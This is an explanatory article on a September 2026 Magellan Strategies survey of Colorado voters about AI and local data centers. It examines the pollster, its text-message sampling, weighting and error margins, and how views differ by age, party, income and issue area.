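# The September 2026 Colorado voter survey on AI and data centers

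## What was the Colorado survey, and who carried it out?

The September 2026 Colorado survey on AI and data centers is a poll of 1,389 registered voters. Magellan Strategies, an opinion research firm in Broomfield, Colorado, published it on September 13, 2026. The release led with three results: 66% of voters have an unfavorable view of artificial intelligence, 77% think it will eliminate jobs, and 82% oppose building a data center in their own city or town. *Colorado 2026 AI & Data Center Opinion Survey*, by the firm's founder, David Flaherty (2026), dates the interviews to August 26 through September 2. Magellan ran a text-to-web survey, inviting people by text message to fill in a questionnaire online.

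The dates matter a little. On the weekend of publication Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put out an essay arguing that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to monitor it safely, and within hours the heads of rival companies agreed that safety should come first. Sara Wilson (2026), in *Majority of Coloradans Dislike AI, New Survey Finds*, reported the two events together for the nonprofit news site Colorado Newsline. But Magellan had finished interviewing well over a week earlier, so the essay cannot have colored anyone's answers. (Also, "Coloradans" in that headline is shorthand. Noncitizens and adults who never registered to vote fall outside the sample.)

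### Data centers and moratoriums

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including AI. When someone in Pueblo types a question into ChatGPT, the computing happens in a data center, possibly several states away. Creating a new AI model takes far more computing, with thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which many data centers remove by evaporating water. This is why the two recurring complaints about data centers in Colorado are about power and water.

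A data center's size is usually measured by the electricity it draws, in megawatts. Colorado has about 60 small to medium data centers, according to an energy analyst interviewed in Michael Booth's Colorado Sun article *What's the status of massive data centers in Colorado?* (2026). Developers built most of them on speculation and lease the computers to other companies. CoreSite is building a larger one in north Denver that will draw 65 to 75 megawatts when all three phases are running, including about 18 from the first phase. A "hyperscale" data center can draw as much electricity as a city. As of June 2026, Booth found nothing under way in Colorado on the scale of the hyperscale projects in Utah and New Mexico.

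Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters across the country whether they knew what a data center is. 72% said yes, and 28% said no or weren't sure. A pollster who asks about data centers therefore has to find out what people know as well as what they want.

A moratorium is a temporary halt on accepting or approving new projects, usually while a government writes rules for them. Unlike a ban, it is supposed to end, though the rules that follow can be nearly as strict. Emma VandenEinde (2026) reported in *Boulder County Commissioners ban large-scale data centers* that the commissioners ended their moratorium in November 2026 by limiting data centers to 50 kilowatts. That limit is less than a thousandth of the power the finished CoreSite project would draw.

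Colorado had no state data center rules when Magellan sent out its texts. Two competing bills had died in the 2026 legislative session, and cities and counties were setting their own policies, some imposing moratoriums and others welcoming developers. Lawmakers will take up the subject again in January 2027, with proposals ranging from a moratorium to tax incentives, according to Colleen Slevin's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026).

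### Magellan Strategies

Magellan Strategies has worked since 2007 for local governments, school districts and special districts (local bodies that provide a particular service, such as fire protection or libraries). Much of that work concerns ballot measures. Colorado's constitution requires governments to get voters' approval before they raise taxes, so a city that wants money for roads has good reason to survey voters first. The projects Magellan lists include a 2025 survey of 1,506 Westminster voters on funding for fire services and roads, a 2024 survey of 1,522 Adams County voters on a new jail, and a general survey of 2,908 Broomfield residents.

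Besides measuring opinion for these clients, the firm helps them win campaigns. In 2022 it advised the campaign for a $17.65 million mill levy override, a voter-approved property tax increase for schools, in the 27J district in the Denver suburbs. The measure passed after more than 20 years of setbacks. Chris Fiedler, the superintendent at the time, credits Magellan with much of that success and now appears on the firm's staff page, Magellan Strategies' *Our Team*.

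Flaherty describes the firm as nonpartisan, but its background is Republican, as its staff page shows. Flaherty held posts at the Republican National Committee and at Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, before founding the company. The co-founder, Jennifer Flaherty, started out in the national committee's redistricting department and has since worked on electoral maps for Republican legislative caucuses and state parties around the country. Local media used to label the firm that way. 9News (2018), a Denver television station, called it "Republican-leaning", and Colorado Politics called it a "GOP polling firm" when reporting its poll on the Republican primary for governor.

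Flaherty is a Republican pollster, but he has publicly criticized his own party. After the 2018 midterms, Magellan surveyed 500 unaffiliated voters, and Flaherty used the results to tell fellow Republicans on television that Donald Trump had cost them the election and that they needed to start talking about problems Coloradans wanted solved.

Magellan Strategies "no longer manages" polling for political campaigns, according to its *Anyone Can Publish a Poll*, and has stopped publishing polls on candidates. Axios' *Trump policies deeply unpopular in Colorado poll* (2025) called the firm's statewide survey an "independent poll" without further comment.

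There is reason to doubt that the firm's old Republican loyalties produced the survey's main results. Republicans were friendlier to AI than Democrats or unaffiliated voters, so shading the numbers toward Republican opinion would have made AI look more popular, and the survey found it unpopular. The firm's closer ties today are to local governments, which are now deciding whether to allow data centers. Those governments don't share one position on the question, so it is hard to say which result would have pleased them.

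### Why the firm paid for it

Magellan designed the survey and paid for it. According to Flaherty, no outside person or organization sponsored the questions, helped to write them or saw them before the interviews began. By contrast, the firm wrote the questions for its 2022 education surveys with Chalkbeat Colorado, an education news outlet. Magellan has also paid for other surveys itself. It says that nobody with an interest in the outcome paid for its 2019 survey on the state's tax limits, and it began interviewing for another self-funded survey, on housing, a week after it finished the AI survey. David Flaherty (2026) reports the answers of the 1,121 registered voters in the housing survey in *Colorado 2026 Housing and Land Use Survey Results*.

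The company gave the survey away, though it normally sells such work. Flaherty's stated reason is that local governments, school districts and policy organizations need clear data on "two issues they are being asked to decide."

Those organizations are also Magellan's customers, and a free survey on a subject that worries them is a good advertisement for the firm's work. Flaherty doesn't say this, but the firm's sales practice supports the inference. In January 2026 Magellan emailed a Larimer County official to offer its services. The email, Magellan Strategies' *Professional Public Opinion Surveys for Counties* (2026), consists largely of slides from the Adams County jail survey, with links to the full results and an offer to draw up a proposal.

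The AI survey also brought publicity. Newsline covered it the day after its release, and Ryan Winger, who directs the firm's data analysis, discussed it on Denver radio station KOA that same week. The station's page, *Ryan Winger Data Analysis at Magellan Strategies on Coloradans’ Views of AI* (2026), quotes the firm as saying that the oil and gas industry could defend a fracking well 100 feet from a school more easily than an AI company could defend a new data center. This is the firm's opinion, drawn from 20 years of polling in the state. Flaherty does not list fracking among the questionnaire's subjects.

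So Magellan had a commercial reason to want attention. It had an equally commercial reason to get the numbers right, since a city council that hires the firm is paying for accuracy. The firm made the second point itself shortly before the AI survey came out, after an outfit called Median Strategies had fooled social media users and at least one campaign with invented election polls. Magellan argued that fakes of this kind make residents less willing to answer real surveys, and that honest pollsters should publish three things:

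- toplines, meaning the results of every question for the whole sample, in the order in which respondents saw them;
- crosstabs, which break the results down by groups such as age, sex and party;
- verbatims, the answers that respondents wrote in their own words.

It released all three for the AI survey.

### The questionnaire

The questionnaire is long, and the headlines covered only a small part of it. On AI, Magellan asked whether people use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, privately and at work, and whether their overall opinion of AI is favorable. Respondents judged how AI would affect jobs and twelve areas of life, including medicine, elections and social media. They also said how comfortable they would be with their local government or school district adopting AI, which Magellan's clients would want to know.

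Magellan also asked voters for their opinions of AI companies and of executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Voters rated their trust in AI companies on eleven measures. They were also asked how important it is to stay ahead of Chinese AI companies, so people who dislike AI could say whether they would still rather see their own country lead in it.

Magellan first asked voters how familiar they were with data centers and what information they had seen about them. It then measured support and opposition at four distances from home, including anywhere in Colorado, in the voter's city or town, and in the voter's neighborhood. Asking about several distances helps distinguish voters who oppose data centers in general from those who object only to one in their neighborhood and may just not want a large industrial building nearby. The 82% figure comes from the question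 about the voter's city or town.

Magellan also asked what local governments should do when a project comes before them. The possible answers included a construction ban and new zoning rules. It then asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with eight statements about data centers. Some were critical, such as the statement that data centers use too much water. At least one was favorable, saying that the benefits to the local economy outweigh the potential impact.

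The survey included five open-ended questions where people could explain their views. One man in Pueblo wrote that AI "has great potential to advance society, if used correctly." Answers like this show what reasons people have in mind when they tick a box, but not how common a view is.

### Colorado's electorate

Magellan weighted its results, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the voter rolls on sex, age, party and congressional district. The makeup of those rolls therefore shapes every topline, and in Colorado the largest group belongs to no party at all. The count closest to the interviews, from August 14, 2026, comes from Independent Voter Project's *Colorado Voter Registration & Party Affiliation Statistics* (2026):

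| Registration | Voters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated | 2,038,329 | 50.7% |
| Democratic | 991,920 | 24.7% |
| Republican | 894,209 | 22.2% |
| Other parties | 97,976 | 2.4% |

Unaffiliated voters thus outnumber Democrats and Republicans combined. This is partly because Colorado lets them choose either party's ballot in a primary election, so they lose little by not joining a party. The columnists Tom Cronin and Bob Loevy (2026), in *Registered voters on the eve of the 2026 primaries*, credit this rule for the growth in their numbers. The pattern holds across most of the state. In June 2026 the unaffiliated share ranged from 31% in Washington County, on the rural Eastern Plains, to 57% in Eagle County, home of the Vail ski resort. Even in Weld County, long a Republican stronghold, only 32% of voters were registered Republicans.

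Unaffiliated voters therefore affect the survey's overall results about as much as all other voters combined. If 10% of unaffiliated voters changed their minds about AI, the statewide figure would move by about five points, compared with about two points for the same change among Republicans.

Unaffiliated voters in Colorado are also disproportionately young. Axios' *New poll decodes Colorado's independent voters* (2025) summarizes a November 2025 poll by the Democratic firm Keating Research, which found that 66% of active voters aged 18 to 34 belong to no party, the largest share of any age group. A difference between unaffiliated voters and Republicans may therefore partly reflect age.

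## How far can the survey's numbers be trusted?

A poll's respondents can match the makeup of Colorado's electorate and still differ from it in their views. How much that matters in this survey depends on which voters Magellan could text, which of them replied, and what the firm did with their answers.

### Reaching voters by text

Flaherty doesn't name the voter list used for the AI survey, but it was almost certainly Colorado's voter registration file, which Flaherty names as the source for the housing survey that began a week later. A voter file suits the job well because it covers exactly the people the survey describes. It also shows each voter's age, party and district, so the pollster knows something even about those who never reply.

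But Magellan can only text people whose cell phone numbers it has. Magellan Strategies' *The Power, Reach, and Flexibility of MMS Text Survey Data Collection* puts the firm's coverage of a Colorado resident or voter population at about 50% on average, sometimes higher after it matches numbers to a sample. The page promotes text surveys, so the firm had no reason to understate the figure. If the AI survey was typical, roughly half of the state's registered voters had no chance of taking part.

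The other half could receive an MMS, a text message that can carry a picture. Magellan's invitations show a logo or image, and the firm says this gets more replies than live telephone calls. Voters who tap the link fill in the questionnaire in their phone's browser, without an interviewer they might try to impress with moderate answers. This also means that no one encourages bored respondents to continue, and this questionnaire asked for more than 40 answers.

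People who reply to texts may not be representative of voters. *What's the Benefit of Interviewers?* (2026), by the survey organization CERC, compared a text-only survey of voters with one that mixed several ways of contacting them. Voters with a textable number differed demographically from those without one, even though all of them came from the same source. The text-only sample also needed more weighting to resemble the electorate. But only 19% of the people who started the text-only survey quit partway, compared with 38% in the mixed one.

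Gallup (2025) ran experiments on its own panel and concluded that members who agree to receive texts may be "high responders", people who tend to answer any survey however the invitation arrives. Those panelists had already signed up to take surveys, so the finding may not apply to Coloradans who hadn't. If it does, text polls overrepresent people who readily answer surveys. That would distort the AI results only if those people think differently about AI from everyone else, and weighting might not correct the distortion.

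### What the weights correct

Age shows best why Magellan had to weight the answers. Wilson reports that 81% of voters aged 18 to 44 dislike AI, against 55% of those aged 45 to 64 and 49% of older voters. Suppose that young people mostly ignored the text. The shares below are invented, to show the arithmetic:

| Age | Share of respondents | Share of voters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 25% | 45% | 1.80 |
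| 45–64 | 35% | 30% | 0.86 |
| 65 and over | 40% | 25% | 0.63 |

Each group's weight is its share of voters divided by its share of respondents. Weighting raises this imaginary survey's estimate of the share of voters who dislike AI from 59% to 65%, because each young respondent counts as nearly two people.

If the young people who answered the text dislike AI more than those who ignored it, weighting makes the error bigger.

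Flaherty doesn't mention education, race or voting history among the weights. Aspect Strategic, another pollster working in Colorado, weighted by all three in a spring poll of 725 women and gender-expansive voters, also recruited by text, according to The Women's Foundation of Colorado's *2026 Poll Toplines* (2026). People who follow polls will probably notice the omission of education first, since college graduates often answer surveys more readily than other people.

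We can roughly estimate how much this omission could matter for data centers. The Rainey Center, a policy organization, found that 36% of college-educated voters nationally view data centers favorably, compared with 24% of other voters. If graduates' share of Magellan's sample were 15 percentage points too high, a gap of that size would make data centers look about 1.8 points more popular than they are (0.15 × 12). The omission probably makes AI look more popular too, since Wilson reports that people with higher incomes like it more. So weighting by education would probably have raised the 66% and the 82% slightly.

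### The margin of error

Magellan's published margin is 2.63 points either way, at 95% confidence. The textbook formula gives exactly that figure:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,389) = 0.0263

Here 1,389 is the number of respondents, and 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split, which is when sampling error is largest. Dividing 0.25 by 1,389 and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives the margin of error, and the error due to chance falls within this margin in 95% of samples. The margin is a little narrower for results further from an even split, about 2.5 points for the 66% result and 2.0 for the 82% result.

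Given the exact match, Magellan evidently made no allowance for weighting. The formula is only right for a simple random sample in which everyone's answer counts equally. When some respondents count almost double, an unusual respondent among them skews the results almost twice as much, which makes the results less stable.

Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. A common approximation is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. The invented age table above gives 1.22. With gender, party and district to correct as well, 1.5 is a reasonable illustrative value, though Magellan's real one could be lower or higher. The margin grows by the square root of the design effect:

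2.63 × √1.5 = 3.2 points

Put another way, the 1,389 respondents would then give about as much precision as 926 people in a simple random sample.

A university poll of the same state supports a design effect of about this size. *Colorado Political Climate Survey* (Sokhey, Glenn and Adler, 2026) reports a margin of error of 4.23 points for about 800 adults, whom YouGov interviewed online in October. The simple formula would give 3.46, which implies a design effect of about 1.5. Many pollsters don't make this adjustment. The Women's Foundation poll states a margin of 3.6 points for 725 people, which is what the simple formula gives. Yet Aspect recruited extra Hispanic, Black and Asian American respondents for that poll and then weighted them back down.

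An extra half point in the margin of error doesn't change the main results. The 66% is 16 points above an even split, nearly ten standard errors even with a design effect of 1.5, so chance alone can't have produced that majority.

The margin of error is wider for smaller groups. For an illustrative subgroup of 350 people, it is 5.2 points, or 6.4 with the same design effect. The margin on the difference between two groups of that size is wider still, because chance can push their results in opposite directions. It is about 7 points before allowing for weighting and 9 after. A five-point gap in the crosstabs between, say, two congressional districts is therefore too small to treat as a real difference.

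### Voters who didn't answer

A margin of error doesn't cover nonresponse bias, which arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. Flaherty's overview gives no response rate, and even a low one wouldn't show that the results are wrong. The results would be biased if people who dislike AI were more willing to answer than otherwise similar people who don't dislike it.

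Differences in who chose to respond could have skewed the results in either direction. Someone angry about a nearby data center had a reason to complete the survey if the invitation mentioned the subject, though Flaherty doesn't quote the invitation. Someone who distrusts technology in general may have been less likely to tap a link in a text from a stranger. Of Magellan's respondents, 60% had used AI tools in the previous year, so the sample was not made up mainly of people who avoid technology.

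Nobody can measure this bias from the survey itself, but the table shows how strong it would have to be to produce Magellan's results if voters were evenly divided on each question. It expresses that strength as the response rate among people on the majority side divided by the rate among everyone else.

| Result | Published share | Response advantage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose a data center in their city or town | 82% | 4.6 times |
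| Expect AI to eliminate jobs | 77% | 3.3 times |
| View AI unfavorably | 66% | 1.9 times |
| Support a ban on building data centers | 55% | 1.2 times |

A 20% difference in willingness to answer seems quite possible on a subject that annoys people, so the 55% for a construction ban could easily be a minority view. For the 66% to be a minority view too, critics of AI would have to be almost twice as willing to answer as everyone else of the same age, sex, party and district, which is a lot but not absurd. For the 82%, they would have to be more than four times as willing, which is very hard to believe.

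The same reasoning applies to voters without a listed cell phone number. If they are half the electorate, and 66% of the other half dislike AI, the overall majority would disappear only if fewer than 34% of voters without a listed number disliked it. CERC's findings suggest that the two groups differ, but nothing in the research suggests that they differ that much.

### Wording and order

Some people have no opinion on AI, and without an "unsure" option they have to pick a side or quit the survey. Magellan Strategies usually offers the option. In its *Montezuma County Voter Opinion Survey Topline Results* (May 2026), voters could choose "Unsure or No Opinion" on most opinion questions. No one chose it when rating the roads, but 17% did when asked whether crime had increased.

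Flaherty's overview of the AI survey doesn't list the answer options, so it's unclear whether Magellan followed its usual practice. If it did, the 66% is a share of all respondents, including the undecided. Otherwise, some of the 66% have no real view. But even if a tenth of the sample had no real view and all of them chose "unfavorable", 56% of the sample would still actually hold an unfavorable view.

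The order of the questions is also uncertain. People who have just answered questions about what AI might do to jobs and elections could be in a worse mood when they reach the questions about the data centers that run it. Flaherty describes the AI questions before the data center questions, but voters may not have seen them in that order. If they did, the order probably had little effect on the 66%, because the question about overall favorability comes right after those about using AI and before any about its effects. It could have affected the 82% more, because voters would have gone through the whole AI section before recalling what they had seen about data centers, much of which may have been bad news about water and power. The eight statements about data centers, several of them critical, would have come last, too late to affect the 82%.

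Change Research, a polling firm, tested a small part of this effect in April 2026 by describing data centers to voters in two ways. Its *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) puts national opposition at 55% when the question mentioned AI and 51% when it didn't. A whole section on AI could have a larger effect than a single mention, but four points is a useful starting estimate.

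Magellan's own work includes a much more extreme case. Magellan Strategies' *Colorado Proposition HH Opinion Survey* (2023) asked likely voters about a state ballot measure that would have cut property taxes and replaced some of the lost revenue with part of the state's surplus. The firm showed them the ballot language, asked 12 questions containing information about the measure's effects, then showed them the same language again. Support fell from 54% to 43%, and opposition rose from 34% to 46%. But 41% of those voters were not at all familiar with the measure at the start, and Magellan was deliberately informing them. The AI questions, as Flaherty describes them, mostly asked for opinions, so their effect was probably smaller. Even subtracting the full 12 points from the 82% opposed would leave 70% opposed.

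### The week of the interviews

Dario Amodei's essay came out too late to affect the answers, but it can still mislead readers of the results because the first sentence of Wilson's article mentions the survey together with industry leaders' calls for a slowdown.

Other news did reach voters before the interviews ended. *Voters are fed up with data centers* (Javaid, 2026), which NPR published three days afterward, describes both parties spending millions of dollars on campaign ads attacking data centers. Colorado was also in a drought, which respondents brought up themselves. One woman in Arapahoe County wrote that the state was "already suffering through a drought and record heat". A survey in a wet spring with no election coming might have found somewhat less worry about water.

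Polling in a single week doesn't make the survey's answers wrong for late August, but they will go out of date quickly because opinion on data centers can change fast. Change Research found that national opposition to building them rose from 14% in March 2025 to 53% in April 2026.

### Magellan's record

Elections are the best test of a pollster, but Magellan no longer publishes polls on candidates. Its older election polls have a mixed record. The firm drew criticism in 2010 for predicting that Tom Tancredo would win the race for governor, which he lost by 15 points. The following year it correctly predicted the winner of a special election for a New York congressional seat.

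In its last poll before the 2018 election for governor, Magellan had the Democrat Jared Polis ahead by 45% to 40%. Polis won by 53.4% to 42.8%, so the poll had the right winner but understated his lead by about six points. With only 500 respondents, chance could account for a miss of that size. The weighting may also have contributed. In *Colorado 2018 General Election Survey Summary*, Flaherty and Sievers (2018) kept Republicans at 35% of the sample to make the results comparable with their previous poll, but acknowledged that the actual turnout might be less Republican. The AI survey avoids this problem because it targets all registered voters, whose party registration is on record, so Magellan didn't have to guess who would turn out.

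The 2018 poll also reached people by telephone, so it is weak evidence about text surveys. Magellan's Proposition HH survey is a closer match, since the firm ran it by text with a sample from the voter file. Magellan called the measure a toss-up, but it lost by almost 19 points. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Proposition HH (STATUTORY)* (2023) lists 682,667 votes for and 995,259 against, or 40.7% in favor. On Magellan's first question, 54% supported the measure, about 13 points more than in the election. On the second, asked after respondents were given information about the measure, 43% were for and 46% against, which is close to the result if nearly all the undecided voters voted no.

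It's impossible to say how much of that was polling error, because the interviews ended four months before the election and voters could have changed their minds during the campaign. The misses at least don't consistently favor one party. Magellan underestimated a Democrat in 2018 and overestimated a measure in 2023 that Democrats liked much more than Republicans did.

The firm's documents also contain occasional mistakes. The first page of the Montezuma County topline lists a sample of 588 voters, but the footer on later pages lists 707. The AI survey's sample size and margin of error are consistent with each other.

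### If several errors point the same way

So far this section has considered each error separately, but in practice errors can add up. One way to gauge their combined effect is to look at results from surveys that used other methods. In August, Embold Research asked 2,045 registered voters nationwide about a data center near where they live, using text-to-web as Magellan did. Three-quarters were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports less opposition, 61%, in a nationally representative survey of adults.

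The two surveys differ in their wording and in whom they interviewed, so the 14-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of texting. If texting had caused the entire gap, subtracting 14 points from Magellan's results would still leave 68% opposed to a data center in their own city or town, down from 82%. The unfavorable share for AI would fall from 66% to 52%, a majority so small that it could be due to chance.

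That is a harsh test, and the true error is probably smaller. But a national survey released the same week as Magellan's gives another reason to be cautious about the AI figure. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that views of AI had worsened sharply since December but were still mixed, while views of data centers were overwhelmingly unfavorable. Colorado voters may dislike AI more than the country does, or Magellan's respondents may dislike it more than Colorado voters as a whole. In the second case, "most voters" would be a safer description than "two-thirds".

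## What do Colorado voters think of AI, and who dislikes it most?

Of the voters Magellan interviewed, 66% have an unfavorable opinion of AI. One woman in Adams County called it "a massive, terrifying economic ticking time bomb." A man in Boulder called generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes pictures, "completely useless."

Favorable opinions are much rarer. Wilson reports them only by party: 48% of Republicans, 25% of unaffiliated voters and 20% of Democrats like AI. Magellan weighted its sample to match the voter rolls, so multiplying each figure by that group's share of registered voters gives a fair estimate for the whole state:

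(0.222 × 48) + (0.507 × 25) + (0.247 × 20) = 28.3

This leaves out members of smaller parties, who are 2.4% of voters. If they like AI about as much as everyone else does, 29% of all voters like it. Another 66% dislike it, so about one voter in twenty took neither side. Apparently Magellan let people say they were unsure or skip the question, and few did.

### Differences between groups

| Group | Unfavorable view of AI |
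|---|---|
| Ages 18–44 | 81% |
| Ages 45–64 | 55% |
| 65 and over | 49% |
| Women | 74% |
| Men | 58% |

Magellan's documents have contained slips before, so it's worth checking that these figures fit the 66%. The figures for women and men do, since 74 and 58 average exactly 66 if each sex is half the sample. The age figures depend on how many voters are under 45. Suppose the rest divide evenly between the two older groups, which gives them an average of 52%. The total then comes to 66% if 48% of voters are under 45:

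(0.48 × 81) + (0.52 × 52) = 65.9

With a different mix of older voters, the share under 45 could be from 42% to 53%. That range is believable, so the figures are consistent.

With about 700 respondents of each sex, chance could produce a gap of five or six points between women and men, so the actual gap of 16 points is too big to be luck. The 26-point gap between the youngest and middle age groups is even less likely to be due to chance. But the six-point gap between the two older groups could easily be chance, as could the five-point gap between unaffiliated voters and Democrats. On this evidence, opinion differs between voters younger and older than about 45, and between Republicans and everyone else.

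### Using AI and disliking it

Of Magellan's respondents, 60% had used AI tools in the previous year, and 66% dislike AI. Even if every nonuser disliked it, they would account for only 40 of those 66 percentage points, and users would account for the other 26. So at least 43% of users dislike AI (26 ÷ 60), and the real figure is probably higher, because some nonusers surely don't mind it.

Someone can find ChatGPT handy for writing emails and still think the country would be better off without it, and a question about overall favorability doesn't separate the two opinions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization. In that survey, 49% of adults used chatbots. Among all adults, 30% said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40%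 expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 31% who expected it to be bad for them personally.

Coloradans who like AI mostly mentioned practical benefits, such as getting through work faster and doing things beyond their own training. A woman in Arapahoe County wrote, "I am more productive with my time." Critics of AI had practical complaints too, such as wrong answers and people losing skills they no longer practice, but they also worried about the environment and the companies in charge.

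Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over, and that the younger group expects more harm from AI. This pattern alone can't show whether using AI makes people like it less, because the two groups differ in many ways besides chatbot use. A fair test would compare users and nonusers of the same age.

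### Why younger voters are so negative

Until recently, young Americans were the least worried about AI. Pew has asked adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give these shares for "more concerned than excited":

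| Year | Ages 18–29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 59% |

Concern among older people jumped in 2023 and then stayed about level, while concern among people under 30 has risen by 16 points in two years. A good explanation for the age pattern should therefore account for this recent change.

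The timing fits the explanation that fear for jobs made young people dislike AI. In 2024, 61% of under-30s expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, and by June 2026 the share was 73%. But 72% of people aged 50 to 64 expected the same. If job fears alone made people dislike AI, Coloradans aged 45 to 64 would dislike it about as much as younger ones do, but they are 26 points less negative. It seems plausible that the same expectation worries people more when they have 40 working years ahead, but this can't be confirmed from Pew's figures.

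Another possibility is that more older people haven't made up their minds. In Pew's national survey in February, 21% of people 65 and over weren't sure how AI would affect society, compared with 8% of under-30s. Overall, 48% of under-30s expected a negative effect, against 35% of those 65 and over. Among those who answered either "negative" or "positive," the shares were 77% and 70%, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to seven.

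Older voters being more likely to have no opinion can't explain much of the age gap in Colorado, because so few voters there took neither side. If all of those voters were over 65, and people over 65 were a quarter of the electorate, a fifth of older voters would have no opinion. The 49% who disliked AI would then be 61% of older voters with an opinion (49 ÷ 80), still 20 points below the figure for voters under 45.

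Young people's experience with chatbots may matter more. Pew Research Center found that 20% of adults under 30 think chatbots hurt their creativity, nearly as many as the 25% who think they help. Among chatbot users, 30% of those under 30 think chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49, 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 9% of those 65 and over. Opinions about productivity and personal relationships varied much less with age. The complaint is specifically about creativity, and students and people early in their careers have the most reason to make it because they are still learning to write, draw or program. The Boulder man who called AI useless also thought it discouraged "critical thought, research, and learning."

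Party accounts for only a small part of the age gap in views of AI. Younger Coloradans are less likely to be registered Republicans, and Republicans like AI more. But even if every Republican in the state were over 45, Republicans would make up only about 43% of older voters. Since they are about 25 points friendlier to AI than other voters, that would produce a gap of about 11 points between young and old, compared with the actual gap of 32 points between the youngest and oldest groups.

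That 32 is hard to match in other polls. In Pew's June survey, the oldest adults were slightly more concerned than the youngest. An early 2026 poll by Climate Power (2026), a climate advocacy group, found the reverse of Colorado's pattern. Among people aged 18 to 34, 47% were optimistic about AI's future development and 36% were pessimistic, while those 65 and over were slightly more pessimistic than optimistic. Magellan's youngest group also includes people up to age 44. In both Pew surveys, people in their 30s and 40s were less negative than those under 30, so including them should have made Colorado's figure for younger voters less negative.

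Younger Coloradans probably dislike AI more than older ones, given how fast young people's opinions have been changing. The 81% figure looks a bit too high, though, and Magellan may have reached an unusually critical set of younger voters by text.

### Republicans and high earners

The party gap ran the other way a few years ago. From 2021 on, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the two parties were level, at 50% and 51% more concerned than excited, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The shift has since continued, at least in opinions of the industry. In Axios's annual poll on company reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026).

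Donald Trump's return to the White House is the obvious explanation. Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI and treats it as a race between the United States and China, which gives Republicans who approve of him a reason to think well of AI and Democrats a reason not to. Colorado has many more voters in the second group. In a 2025 Magellan poll, 59% disapproved of Trump's performance, Axios reported.

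Even so, the 28 points between Colorado's Republicans and Democrats are far more than Pew found. Some of this must be the question. A Republican who worries about AI but wants America to build it first could tell Pew "more concerned than excited" and tell Magellan "favorable." The Arapahoe County woman who praised her own productivity also wrote, "if we don't lead with AI someone else will." (She doesn't give her party.)

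Opinions of AI also improve with income, reaching nearly an even split among people who make at least $200,000 a year. Some of them may approve of AI because they have profited from the boom, but age could also explain the pattern. Few people earn that much in their twenties, and among voters over 45 of all incomes, about 52% view AI unfavorably. A mostly middle-aged high-income group would therefore be close to evenly split even if income had no effect. If the group also contains more men than women, its unfavorable share would be lower still. Wilson's figures break voters down by one trait at a time, so they can't show how much of the income pattern would remain among people of the same age and sex.

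### Medicine, social media and elections

Magellan asked about AI's likely effect on twelve areas of life, and Wilson gives results for three of them. Voters were most positive about medicine, where 40% expect a benefit. They were most negative about social media, where 74% expect harm, and elections, where 73% do.

Medicine had the best result of the twelve areas, though only 40% of voters expect AI to help it. That is still more than the estimated 29% who like AI overall, so at least one voter in nine expects AI to help medicine without having a favorable view of AI. The share who expect AI to harm social media is also larger than the share who dislike AI, so at least 8% of voters expect this harm but don't dislike AI. Voters seem to have judged each area to some extent on its merits, rather than just repeating their general opinion of AI.

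Colorado voters may be more pessimistic than the nation about AI in general, but their views on AI in medicine are close to what Pew found nationally in 2024. That year, 44% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, according to The Next Web (2026), while only 17% expected a positive effect on the country as a whole.

### Executives

The worst ratings in Wilson's article are for individual tech leaders. Most of Magellan's respondents have an unfavorable view of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg (91%), Amazon founder Jeff Bezos (82%) and OpenAI's Sam Altman (61%).

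Dislike of AI can't be the main reason for these ratings. If 91% of voters dislike Zuckerberg and 29% like AI, at least 20% must do both, which is more than two-thirds of the people who like AI. The order of the ratings doesn't fit that explanation either, because Altman, who runs the company that makes ChatGPT and is the one most closely identified with AI, has the least bad rating.

Altman is also the least famous of the executives. Two national polls for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, show how much this matters. Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025) covers the first, a June 2025 poll of 541 registered voters, and Tech Oversight Project (2025) published its ratings for all the executives. The second poll, from Tech Oversight Project (2026), was in January 2026.

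| Unfavorable view | Colorado, Aug.–Sept. 2026 | U.S. voters, June 2025 | National poll, Jan. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 91% | 74% | 49% |
| Bezos | 82% | 67% | n/a |
| Altman | 61% | 50% | 30% |

In January, 44% of respondents had no opinion of Altman, compared with 18% for Zuckerberg. Among those with an opinion, 53% disliked Altman and 60% disliked Zuckerberg. In June 2025, the corresponding shares were 78% and 83%. People who have an opinion of Altman therefore like him only slightly better than Zuckerberg, and the smaller share of Colorado voters who dislike him may mostly reflect voters who had never heard of him.

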